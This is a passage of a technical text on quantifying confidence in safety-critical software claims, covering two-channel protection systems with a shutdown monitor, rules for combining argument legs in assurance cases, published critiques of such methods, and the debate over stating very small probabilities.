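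Littlewood and Rushby offer two interpretations. Claims far below 10⁻⁵ may deserve suspicion, especially if they depend on a tiny probability of common-cause failure. They note that the A340 fuel emergency was essentially a common-cause failure. Alternatively, their method may be too crude for such targets, because it uses one number both for real common-cause failures and for dependence between beliefs. That criticism is fair, but a more refined method would still need evidence about the requirements, and none yet supports a figure as low as 10⁻⁷.

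### Multiplying the claims and adding the doubts

Littlewood and Povyakalo found a way to avoid judging the dependence. The assessor makes a claim about each channel and states a doubt about each claim, then multiplies the claimed bounds and adds the doubts. In an example from Littlewood and Rushby, an assessor is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴. The doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸.

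If both claims are true, the system's pfd is below the product of the two claimed values. That product can be too low only if at least one claim is false, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the two doubts, however closely the doubts are connected.

But an assessor with 85% confidence in 10⁻⁸ could still have to put the probability of failure on the next demand at about 5%. The two claims don't limit how bad the system could be if they are wrong. In the worst case, there is a 5% chance that both are false and that the system fails on every demand.

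To get a lower figure, the assessor has to limit how bad the bad cases can be. In one of Littlewood and Povyakalo's examples, the assessor is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻². The worst-case average is again about 5%. If the assessor is also *certain* that A's pfd is below 10⁻³ and B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻¹, the average falls to 10⁻⁵, but a regulator would want to know what justifies that certainty.

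Another of their results uses the mean and standard deviation of the assessor's beliefs about each channel. The system's average pfd is always less than

(mean for A + standard deviation for A) × (mean for B + standard deviation for B).

The defenders of Sizewell B's figures relied on pessimism to offset dependence between the channels. When one channel may be perfect, this formula shows that adding one standard deviation to each channel's mean is pessimistic enough. If each standard deviation is four times its mean, the resulting bound is 25 times the product of the means.

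None of this removes the common-cause doubt. An assessor who thinks there is a 10⁻⁵ chance that a shared mistake has ruined both channels must include that chance in their beliefs about each channel. Both standard deviations are then large enough that the bound cannot fall below 10⁻⁵.

### When one channel fails in testing

The two-channel formula is conservative for a system about to go into service. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, asked what happens when an assessor builds the formula's assumptions into a prior and then updates on test results. Popov compared a *black-box* model, which records only whether the whole system succeeded, with a *white-box* model, which records what each channel did.

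| Test result | Black-box conclusion | White-box conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Neither channel fails | The system looks better | The system looks better |
| Only the monitor fails | The system looks better | The monitor is imperfect, and the system is no better than the controller |
| Only the controller fails | The system looks better | The monitor is certainly perfect |
| Both fail | The system is imperfect | The monitor is imperfect, and the system is no better than the controller |

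In the second row, the monitor fails but the controller keeps the plant safe, so the black-box model counts the test as a success. Yet the failure has disproved the claim that the monitor is perfect, and the whole argument depends on that claim. The black-box model can also be too optimistic when nothing fails. In Popov's numerical example, 5,000 tests without a failure led to a more favourable conclusion with the black-box model than with the white-box one.

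The white-box conclusion in the third row is absurd. A controller with a pfd of 10⁻³ is bound to fail sooner or later, and one such failure should not prove anything about the monitor. The conclusion follows from the assumption, chosen for its pessimism, that an imperfect monitor fails whenever the controller does. Under that assumption, the monitor must be perfect because it worked when the controller failed.

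Popov also showed that, under these assumptions, the system's pfd is zero with probability 1 − pB, where pB is the monitor's probability of imperfection, and otherwise equals the controller's pfd. An assessor with a full set of beliefs about the controller can therefore calculate the distribution of the system's pfd. Popov then looked for the prior that leaves the lowest probability of perfection after a clean record. Under that prior, an imperfect monitor has the same pfd as the controller and fails on the same demands, so clean tests do the least to distinguish it from a perfect one. Popov considers priors of this kind hard to justify and thinks researchers should look for other ways to combine perfection with conservatism.

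The criticism does not refute Littlewood and Rushby's bound, because they start with beliefs that already take account of all the evidence and only then assume the worst about an imperfect monitor. Popov puts the pessimistic assumption into the prior, which the test results then update. An assessor can avoid the problem by first updating realistic beliefs about each channel and then applying the worst case.

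Suppose the controller fails once and the monitor catches the failure. If the assessor thinks an imperfect monitor would miss half of the demands that defeat the controller, the monitor's probability of imperfection falls from 2 × 10⁻³ to 10⁻³. The assessor can make this update only if the operators record what both channels did on every demand.

Popov's analysis also shows that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels may start out independent but become dependent after the channels have run together without a failure. The assessor should either test the channels separately, as with the monitor's 30,000 simulated demands, or check that C is still large enough.

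### Shutdowns that nobody needed

All the figures so far concern *failures of omission*, in which the plant needs a shutdown and doesn't get one. A backup can also cause a *failure of commission* by cutting the power when nothing is wrong. With two channels, both have to fail for the plant to miss a necessary shutdown, but either can cause an unnecessary one.

The engineers therefore need to specify and prove two properties. The monitor must cut the power when the readings leave the safe range, and it must not cut the power otherwise. A monitor that cuts the power continuously has the first property perfectly. Littlewood and Rushby give the monitor a separate probability of imperfection for each kind of failure, and bound the rate of unnecessary shutdowns that it causes by

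(rate if the monitor is imperfect in this way) × (probability that it is).

Here the assessor can't just assume the worst about an imperfect monitor, because the plant spends nearly all its time in a normal state and a bad enough monitor could shut it down every few minutes. Suppose that the probability of this kind of imperfection is 2 × 10⁻³, and that tests suggest an imperfect monitor would cause at most one unnecessary shutdown a month. The expected number is then 12 × 0.002 = 0.024 a year, or about one every 42 years. (These figures are invented.)

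At two demands a year, the controller alone would miss about 0.002 shutdowns a year, and the monitor prevents nearly all of those failures. The monitor is therefore worth installing if a missed shutdown is more than about twelve times as bad as an unnecessary one, which is surely true for a plant that can overheat.

The balance can be different in an aircraft, where switching something off may itself be dangerous. Experts from certification authorities in the Americas and Europe have suggested backing up complex flight software with simpler or different designs. One such arrangement is a simple monitor that watches a system in continuous use and raises an alarm when it behaves unsafely. Littlewood and Rushby bound the rate of undetected failures by

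M + FA × PB,

where FA is the main system's failure rate, PB is the monitor's probability of imperfection, and M is the failure rate of anything the two share, such as sensors. They think that careful design can make M small, in which case a modest PB of 10⁻³ already reduces the risk a great deal.

Ruling out false alarms may require much stronger evidence, because only the monitor can prevent them. Littlewood and Rushby suggest a probability of imperfection of about 10⁻⁶ if a false alarm would be serious. If tests show that even an imperfect monitor rarely raises false alarms, about 10⁻³ could be enough. The requirement also depends on what happens after the alarm. In the A340, a false fuel warning would probably have led the pilots to work through a standard checklist. On Flight 903, the response was an automatic reset that blanked the instruments, and Littlewood and Rushby conclude that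 a monitor was probably the wrong design for that job.

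## Combining a proof with tests and other lines of argument

The shutdown monitor now has a machine-checked proof and a record of 30,000 tests without a failure. The conservative calculation used the proof to set a prior and the tests to update it. Assurance cases more often present the two as separate *argument legs*, each a self-contained line of evidence and reasoning for the same claim. Testing a monitor that already has a proof adds a second leg, which changes only how confident the assessor can be. This differs from adding a second channel, since installing the monitor beside the controller made the plant itself safer.

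British defence standard 00-55 suggested pairing a proof with statistical testing. The safety case for the primary protection software at Sizewell B also combined two lines of argument, one about the quality of the design process and one about direct evaluation of the finished system. Engineers had used such combinations for years without a theory of how much confidence the second argument adds.

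### Doubt about evidence and doubt about assumptions

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, made a tentative start on one. A leg can mislead the assessor because its evidence is too weak or because its assumptions are false. Suppose a system handles 4,603 test demands without failing. For someone with no other information, this gives 99% confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³, provided that the tests resemble real use and the demands are independent. Write α for the remaining 1% doubt about the evidence and p for the chance that the assumptions are false. If the assessor pessimistically treats the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, then

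doubt ≤ α(1 − p) + p.

If p is also 1%, the total is about 2%. More testing can reduce α, but it cannot bring the total below p.

A proof leg has a different weak point. Its main assumption is that the formal specification captures what the plant needs. If that is true and the proof is valid, the system has no faults at all, so the doubt is simply the chance that the assumption is false. A system without faults also has a pfd below 10⁻³, which means that both legs support the same claim. With both in place, the claim can be false only if the proof's assumptions are false and the tests fail to reveal the problem:

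doubt ≤ P(both sets of assumptions false) + α × P(only the proof's assumptions false).

The benefit depends heavily on how often the two sets of assumptions are false together. In this table α is 10%, and each set of assumptions has a 10% chance of being false:

| Argument | Confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³ |
|---|---|
| Tests alone | 81% |
| Proof alone | 90% |
| Both, with independent assumptions | 98.1% |
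| Both, with a 5% chance that both sets are false | 94.5% |
| Both, with assumptions that are always true or false together | 90% |

In the last row, the tests add nothing to the proof.

Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that the assumptions will be independent. An assessor who discovers that the tests did not resemble real use may suspect that the engineers also misunderstood the plant in other ways, and so wrote the wrong specification. The assumptions are even more closely linked if the engineers derive the test oracle from the specification they used in the proof. If that specification wrongly requires three high readings, the proof and all 30,000 tests will succeed anyway. An oracle that checks whether a simulated plant overheats would catch the mistake, because engineers can write it without the monitor's specification.

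Engineers can try to choose lines of argument with complementary weaknesses, though those that assume less usually need more evidence. Even in the sciences, repeated experiments and rival laboratories offer limited reassurance. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study showing that physicists were overconfident for more than a century about how accurately they had measured physical constants.

Evidence from one leg can also affect the other. A single genuine test failure defeats the proof leg and leaves only the tests to support the case. The testers would then need 6,635 successful demands alongside that failure to restore 99% confidence in a pfd below 10⁻³.

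For choosing a second leg, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, derive a useful rule from Bayes' theorem. New evidence multiplies confidence in a claim by

P(new evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(new evidence),

where both probabilities take account of the evidence already in hand. The best new evidence is therefore something the assessor would expect if the claim were true but would otherwise find surprising. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident after a long test campaign. Another batch of similar tests is certain to pass if the claim is true and has a 90% chance of passing even if it is false. A pass raises confidence only to 90.9%. If a proof would succeed 95% of the time for a true claim and 5% of the time for a false one, a successful proof raises confidence to 99.4%. (These figures are invented.)

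### A network for a proof and a test campaign

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied the same pair of legs with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain quantities directly influence which others. For each quantity, an expert gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that influence it. The rules of probability then determine how evidence about one quantity changes belief in the rest.

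| Quantity | What directly influences it |
|---|---|
| Whether the specification is right | Nothing else in the network |
| Whether the test oracle is right | The specification |
| The system's true pfd | The specification |
| Whether verification succeeds | The specification and the pfd |
| Whether the tests show any failures | The oracle and the pfd |
| Whether the assessor accepts the claim | The verification and test results |

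Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assumed that any system passes verification against a wrong specification and that a wrong test oracle never reports a failure. They solved the network with algebra, instead of feeding numbers into a software tool, to see why the answers came out as they did.

In one example, the expert thinks the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the system passes both verification and 4,602 tests. With these results, the doubt that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 10⁻³ is 0.022% if the test oracle is certain to be right even when the specification is wrong. If the oracle is certain to be wrong whenever the specification is, the same results leave a doubt of 9.8%, almost 450 times larger.

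With more moderate beliefs, a second leg is useful, but it reduces doubt by less than it would if the two legs were independent. In another example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and the two together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the separate doubts would give 1.4%.

### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found that a perfect test record can make an assessor less confident. In their example, the assessor starts 99.6% confident that the pfd is below 10⁻³. The system then passes 17,921 tests without a failure, and confidence falls to 66.8%.

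The assessor in this example expects a correctly specified system to be good but not perfect, with a pfd of about 4 × 10⁻⁴. At that rate, the tests should have produced about seven failures. A broken oracle would explain why there were none. Imagine 100,000 systems in proportions that match the assessor's beliefs:

| Specification | Oracle | Systems before the tests | Systems that pass every test |
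|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 99,419 | about 657 |
| Right | Wrong | 164 | 164 |
| Wrong | Right | 8 | almost none |
| Wrong | Wrong | 409 | 409 |

Before the tests, about 0.4% of the systems have a wrong specification. Of the 1,230 systems that remain afterwards, 409 (33%) have one, and nearly all of those 409 have a pfd far above 10⁻³. The tests eliminate most of the good systems, because good systems with working oracles usually show one or two failures.

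The fall in confidence depends on four beliefs:

- Even a correctly specified system would probably fail a few times in so many tests.
- A wrong oracle hides failures.
- A wrong oracle usually comes with a wrong specification.
- A system built to a wrong specification is usually bad.

The monitor's assessor doesn't hold the first belief. The assessor gave the monitor a 99.8% probability of perfection and therefore expected a clean record, so seeing one gives little reason to doubt the oracle.

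A successful proof can have a similar effect. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the proof and the tests each raise confidence when used alone, but adding the proof to the tests lowers it:

| | No proof | Successful proof |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 80.0% | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% | 96.7% |

Littlewood and Wright's figures suggest that the proof contributes more to this result than the tests do, although they explain it mainly by the tests, which make the assessor more suspicious of the oracle and therefore of the specification. The tests raise the probability of a wrong specification only from 0.034% to 0.042%, but adding the proof raises it to 3.7%. The assessor in this example thinks that even a correctly specified system has only about a 1% chance of being perfect, so an attempt to verify it against the right specification would nearly always fail.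 Success is therefore a sign that the specification is wrong. An assessor could reasonably think this way about a large program that someone unexpectedly claims to have proved, but hardly about a program of a few lines.

Littlewood and Wright could not find a case in which adding failure-free tests to a successful proof lowered confidence when the proof and the tests each raised it on their own. In one case, however, nearly 20,000 such tests raised confidence only from 67.018% to 67.025%.

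Claiming perfection instead of a low pfd removes part of the problem. A perfect system is certain to pass every test in this model, so

P(perfect after clean tests) = P(perfect) ÷ P(clean tests),

which can't be smaller than P(perfect). The same argument applies if the system has already passed verification. This is another reason to state the monitor's claim as perfection.

Littlewood and Wright admit that some of the beliefs in their examples are unlikely to match those of real experts, and they take no position on how often such effects occur in practice. But the results surprised them, even though their model has only six quantities. They warn that someone who simply entered numbers into a network tool might trust the output without noticing anything odd. Their results also show that the analogy with channels fails, because adding a favourable leg can make an argument less convincing,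 whereas adding a second channel never makes a system that needs only one working channel less reliable (leaving aside unnecessary shutdowns).

### Six ways to combine confidence

A full assurance case may have hundreds of claims, so building a network for all of them would be laborious. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, propose simpler rules for Assurance 2.0, their method of writing and checking assurance cases. The method arranges claims in a tree. Each parent claim rests on several subclaims and often on a *sideclaim*, which states the conditions under which the subclaims are enough. For example, the claim that a plant is safe may rest on one subclaim for each hazard, with a sideclaim that the list of hazards is complete. Reviewers check that the argument is logically sound and look for objections that would defeat it before they calculate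 how confident they should be.

The appropriate rule depends on why the parent claim has several subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby apply each rule to three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| Rule | When it applies | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | Every subclaim must hold, and they may be related in any way | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 55% |
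| Product | Every subclaim must hold, and they are independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61.2% |
| Cumulative | Each subclaim builds on the ones before it | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76.1% |
| Partitioned | Each subclaim deals with a separate part of the concerns | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 | 86.5% |
| Contained | One subclaim covers everything that the others cover | The largest of the three | 90% |
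| Diverse | Each subclaim deals with the same concerns in an independent way | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 99.7% |

The cumulative calculation uses new figures for the second and third subclaims, 89% and 95%, because each figure must be the confidence in that subclaim given that the earlier ones are true. In the partitioned calculation, the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are each part's share of the total concern. In every case, the assessor then multiplies the result by the confidence in the sideclaim.

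Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the product and the sum of doubts for every step, but they withdrew that advice in August 2025. In both calculations, confidence falls towards the top of the tree, so it is always very low for the main claim of a large case. Both also ignore the structure of the argument, because the result depends only on the figures at the bottom. Deleting a whole branch of evidence therefore raises the calculated confidence, as Bloomfield and Rushby had already noticed in 2024, and adding a test campaign to a proof lowers it.

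Multiplying probabilities is still right for a chain of events that must all happen. Bloomfield and Rushby take an example from Barrett and colleagues, who assessed a claim that operators would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. The operators would have to detect the attack (48%), revise the safety case (81%) and take the system offline (56%). Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the probability that all three happen is their product, 21.8%. The three doubts add up to more than 100%, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a confidence of zero.

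For subclaims with more complicated connections, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network. Their example resembles the testing half of Littlewood and Wright's. With invented probabilities, successful tests raise confidence that a system is correct from 98.5% to 99.5%, but an incorrect system still has a 33% chance of passing. The main weakness is the oracle, which nobody has checked. If the engineers establish before testing that the specification is easy to test against, the chance that an incorrect system passes falls to 13%, and confidence after a pass rises to 99.85%.

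### The monitor under two rules

Suppose the claim is that the monitor's pfd is below 10⁻⁴. The proof gives 99.8% confidence, since a perfect monitor certainly meets the claim. The 30,000 clean tests give about 95%, for an assessor who began by treating all pfds as equally likely. (That prior is less cautious than it looks.)

Under the sum of doubts, the total doubt is

0.002 + 0.05 = 0.052,

so confidence is 94.8%, which is lower than the proof provides by itself. This is the wrong rule, because the claim needs only one of the legs to be right. The sum of doubts does suit the inside of the proof leg, where the assessor has already used it to add the doubts about the formal statement, the gaps and the checker.

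The rule for diverse subclaims gives

0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001,

or 99.99% confidence. The doubt is 520 times smaller than under the sum of doubts, from the same evidence. But this rule assumes that the legs fail independently, and the assessor has already set aside 0.0002 of the doubt about the proof for mistakes that the oracle shares. The tests help only with the remaining 0.0018:

0.0002 + 0.0018 × 0.05 = 0.00029.

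Bloomfield and Littlewood's 2004 formula then gives a confidence of 99.97% with the monitor's figures. The doubt is about three times larger than the diverse rule gives, and over two thirds of it comes from mistakes that the two legs share.

The assessor can't use 0.00029 as a new probability of imperfection in the two-channel calculation, because a monitor with a pfd just below 10⁻⁴ meets this claim without being perfect.

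Bloomfield and Rushby would handle the shared mistakes through the sideclaim, which states that the legs are diverse and independent enough. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis (automated inspection of the code) gives 90%, which combine to 99.5%. With 90% confidence in the sideclaim, the final figure is 89.5%. They read this as a sign that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is doubtful. But 89.5% is lower than the confidence from either leg alone, so the calculation has the fault that they criticise in the older rules. Multiplying by the sideclaim gives the assessor no credit at all if the legs turn out to be related, when even completely overlapping legs would still justify 95%. Averaging the two possibilities gives

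0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% ≈ 99%.

### Counterexamples from NASA

Any rule of this kind has to deal with the objections that two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, raised in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). They examined twelve published methods, most of which used Bayesian networks or Dempster–Shafer theory (a way of recording belief for a claim, belief against it and remaining uncertainty). When they changed some inputs in the methods' own worked examples, nine of the twelve methods gave implausible answers. Of the other three, two had no example that the researchers could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for the purpose.

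In several methods for scoring an argument, good evidence about some hazards hid bad evidence about another. In one example, the engineers say they have eliminated 20 of 21 hazards, with formal verification as evidence. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the verification result for one hazard with strong evidence that that hazard remained, the overall score fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, which was still acceptable by that method's standard.

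The score also depended on how engineers divided up the hazards. Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the well-controlled hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and reported that the score fell from 0.77 to 0.08. The 0.08 appears to be a slip, since it comes from dividing by 21 when only three hazards are left, and dividing by three gives 0.56. The objection still stands, because relabelling the hazards should not change the score by that much.

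In a third example, reducing confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Someone with almost no confidence that the list is complete should not be 86% sure that the system is safe just because engineers have dealt with every hazard on it.

### Does the new method escape?

Bloomfield and Rushby say that none of these counterexamples applies to their method. They are right about the incomplete hazard list. Their method treats completeness as a sideclaim, so 90% confidence in the treatment of the listed hazards becomes 89.9% if the list is almost certainly complete and 0.09% if it is almost certainly incomplete.

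Bloomfield and Rushby's answer about dividing up hazards is less satisfying. If one subclaim has 95% confidence and another has 50%, the simple average is 72.5%. Splitting the stronger subclaim into ten parts, each with 95% confidence, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this example contrived and expect that an assessor would have less confidence in each part. Their partitioned rule already provides a better answer. If the ten parts share the weight of the original subclaim, the result stays at 72.5%, so the problem arises only when all subclaims are weighted equally.

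One poorly controlled hazard among many is a harder problem. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their calculations are not very sensitive to a single weak subclaim, and they rely on the logical review to reject the argument before anyone calculates. The review should catch a plainly false subclaim. But suppose reviewers accept twenty subclaims, each saying that one hazard is under control, with 99% confidence in nineteen and 60% in the other. The average confidence is 97%, yet the chance that all twenty hazards are under control is at most 60%.

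A weighted average gives the chance that the system copes with *one* hazard, picked at random according to the weights. This suits operating conditions that occur one at a time, such as day and night, but not a claim that every hazard is under control. In Bloomfield and Rushby's own hazard example, confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% have a weighted average of 90.5%. If the claim needs all three subclaims to be true, confidence in it is at most 80% and could be as low as 65%, the figure given by the sum of doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend the two older calculations as supplementary checks, because both react strongly to a weak subclaim. For a claim about every hazard, the assessor should rely on those calculations instead of the average.

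Graydon and Holloway had anticipated the reply that their inputs were implausible. They reused the original authors' weights and judgments where they could, and they argue that the burden of proof lies with anyone who proposes a method. They suggest testing whether different assessors get similar figures from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments about one system give similar figures, and whether systems with higher figures have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby's report supports the new rules with derivations and worked examples but no tests of this kind.

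## Judging whether the number means anything

Rushby suggested a probability of 10⁻⁴ that the formal statement behind a proof is wrong. But the shutdown monitor has only one formal statement, and it is either right or wrong. The figure could mean that about one in 10,000 statements written the same way would be wrong. It could also mean that the assessor is as sure of this statement as of drawing a white ball from an urn with 9,999 white balls and one black one. These readings need different evidence, and the monitor's assessor has little of either kind.

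### A frequency among possible programs

Read as a frequency, the probability of imperfection is the proportion of imperfect programs among those that comparable teams might have written for the same job. Littlewood and Rushby weight each program by how likely the development process was to produce it, so a harder job raises the probability and a better process lowers it.

This gives the number a definite meaning, but nobody can sample the collection, because the developers wrote only one monitor and the other programs do not exist. The assessor can instead count errors in real specifications, but must decide which ones are comparable to the monitor's. Most of one group of specifications written by hand in Z had flaws, whereas a review confirmed errors in only 0.5% of one recent AI model's translations of textbook theorems. The monitor's formula is short and has been carefully challenged,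 so it belongs in neither group.

This is the *reference-class problem*. Any case belongs to many groups, and the groups have different frequencies. A group that resembles the monitor more closely makes the comparison fairer but has fewer members to count. The narrowest group contains only this monitor, so its frequency is either zero or one.

Operating records have the same problem. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) considers a company that wants to run critical software on an existing operating system and has logs of about 10⁸ hours without a relevant failure. Normally, 4.6 × 10⁷ hours would be enough for 99% confidence in a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour. But the calculation is valid only if the inputs in the new use have exactly the same distribution as those in the logs. An operating system's behavior can depend on everything it has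 received since it started, so each run from start-up to shutdown counts as one very long input, which is unlikely ever to occur again. Ladkin and Littlewood do not see how anyone could show that the future inputs will have the same distribution.

They also describe a program whose developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. A long failure-free record from places with a good GPS signal would not have revealed this dependence.

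### A degree of belief

In practice, the assessor's figure is a belief, not a measurement, as Littlewood and Rushby say of the numbers in their formula. They connect belief to frequency by treating the frequency as unknown. The assessor spreads belief over its possible values and uses the average.

The average doesn't show how much the assessor would revise it after new evidence. Suppose one assessor is certain that the process produces 1.09 wrong statements in 10,000. Another is 90% sure that it produces one in 100,000, but sees a 10% chance that it produces one in 1,000. Both report an average of 1.09 × 10⁻⁴. If someone then finds a wrong statement in another product of the same process, the first assessor's figure for the monitor stays the same, while the second's rises to about 9.2 × 10⁻⁴.

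Other people can rely on an assessor's beliefs only if the assessor is *calibrated*, which means, for example, that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Calibration is almost impossible to confirm for very small probabilities. Suppose an assessor gives each of 100 specifications a 10⁻⁴ chance of being wrong, and all turn out to be right. That result is only 1.09 times as likely if the true error rate is 10⁻⁴ as if it is 10⁻³. To raise the ratio to 20, the assessor would need about 3,300 correct specifications, and someone would have to establish that each one was correct.

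Bad calibration is easier to detect. If three of the 100 specifications were wrong, the figure of 10⁻⁴ would be untenable, because at that rate only about one in six million groups of 100 would contain three or more errors. A few audits could therefore expose a very overconfident assessor, but even a career's worth would not be enough to show that a good assessor's figures are accurate.

The available evidence about experts is discouraging but indirect. The 12 experts who assessed a nuclear safety function disagreed widely, and physicists were long overconfident about their measurements of physical constants. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) adds the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model omitted the contribution from one form of lithium. People remember these cases because the experts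 were wrong, so the cases are weak evidence of how often experts are wrong, and none of them measures how well anyone judges a chance of one in 10,000.

An advisory subcommittee of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, was sceptical when researchers proposed asking experts for such judgments about software. The experts would supply probabilities and help convert a program's fault density into a failure rate. The subcommittee worried about bias and the difficulty of the conversion.

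### The case against the numbers

Engineers can check only some of the inputs to the plant's calculation. About 4,600 failure-free tests would support the controller's pfd of 10⁻³ with 99% confidence, and technicians can compare the sensors with a reference thermometer. But the events behind the monitor's probability of imperfection and the common-cause doubt, C, are too rare for anyone to check those figures. This is an argument against stating those two probabilities, but not against stating probabilities in general.

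Another argument is that a number hides the judgment behind it. The monitor's probability of imperfection, 2 × 10⁻³, is mostly the sum of two judgments, one based loosely on translation errors in textbook mathematics and the other on a review of the boundary code. When an engineer copies the total into a spreadsheet for the whole plant, it looks just like the controller's 10⁻³, which came from testing. The assessor can record where each figure came from, but that doesn't help someone who sees only the final result.

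Graydon and Holloway, among others, worry that people will read more precision into numbers than the evidence supports. The usual example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was destroyed in 1986. Engineers were seriously concerned that the O-rings, the seals in its booster rockets, would lose their resilience in the cold. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, managers relied instead on numerical estimates that made too little allowance for unknowns.

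*Challenger* shows that a number with little data behind it should not override specific evidence of danger. By a similar rule, the FAA does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience shows that the failure can happen. But *Challenger* is a weak argument for using words instead, because the engineers expressed their concerns in words and the managers overrode them.

Leveson, who tested N-version programming with Knight, has long objected to probabilistic safety claims for software on different grounds. Reliability and safety are different properties, because software can meet its requirements and still contribute to an accident, as the A340's fuel computers did. This is a strong objection to any failure rate that counts only departures from written requirements. It is weaker against a probability of imperfection, because a perfect system must also have the right requirements. But the assessor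 then has to include doubt about the requirements, which is the hardest part to estimate and the most tempting to leave out.

### The case for stating them

Somebody has to decide whether the plant may operate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that people have to derive them from experts' qualitative judgments. The *Challenger* decision wasn't based on large statistical trials either. When doing nothing is one of the options, people have to choose using whatever rough evidence they have.

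The choice itself implies a number. Suppose a missed shutdown would cost $10 billion, the plant is worth $1 million a year more than the best alternative, and it faces two demands a year. (These figures are invented.) Operating it makes sense only if the probability of failure on demand is below

1,000,000 ÷ (2 × 10,000,000,000) = 5 × 10⁻⁵.

A regulator who weighs costs and benefits this way and approves the plant has accepted, at least implicitly, that the probability is below 5 × 10⁻⁵.

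Leaving out a doubt also amounts to estimating it as zero. Zhu (2005), in *Integrating Software Behavior into Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, found that risk assessments of the time overwhelmingly neglected software's contribution to risk. Even a poor estimate of that contribution is unlikely to be further from the truth than zero. Chu, Yue and colleagues (2013), working for the American nuclear regulator, were exploring how to add software failures to the risk models for nuclear plants.

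Describing a probability in words can mislead people as badly as giving a number. Before the failed American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, advisers said it had a "fair chance" of success. Bloomfield and Rushby, who take the example from the statistician David Spiegelhalter, say that people interpreted the phrase differently and that this contributed to the failure. Even defined terms can be broad. A failure condition that the FAA calls "remote" can have a probability anywhere from about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

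Numbers also help show which doubt matters most. In the two-channel calculation, a better proof would hardly lower the plant's total, while halving C would nearly halve it. Describing the monitor as having "a strong proof and carefully reviewed requirements" hides this difference by making the two sound equally secure. The exact figures are uncertain, but without any figures the engineers might have spent another year on the proof.

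### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Suppose an expert report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the chance of a catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

In their example, the argument looks very solid, with only one chance in a thousand of a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. The result is

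10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

which is a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken. When a calculated risk is fairly high, allowing for a flaw in the argument matters much less. Ord and colleagues give the example of a change from 10% to 10.001%.

Estimating that one argument in a thousand is flawed is not especially harsh. Ord and colleagues cite a study by Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues of retractions in biomedical journals. The raw rate was about 6 in 100,000 papers, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Retractions are a crude measure of flawed arguments, since some involve misconduct and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues also found that hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug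 doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic.

One of their real examples is the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same form. Physicists put an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year on the risk, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 10⁻⁴ chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw. The argument treated the survival of planets and stars as evidence of safety, but observers can exist only where their own planet has survived.

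The repaired argument gave a risk below 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the flawed one had. A conclusion of safety can thus be correct even if the argument for it is flawed, so the method's result depends heavily on the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that this chance is the hardest part to estimate. For the Brookhaven collider, a 0.3% chance of error adds more than 2 × 10⁻⁹ to the risk only if the chance of a catastrophe given an error is above about 7 × 10⁻⁷.

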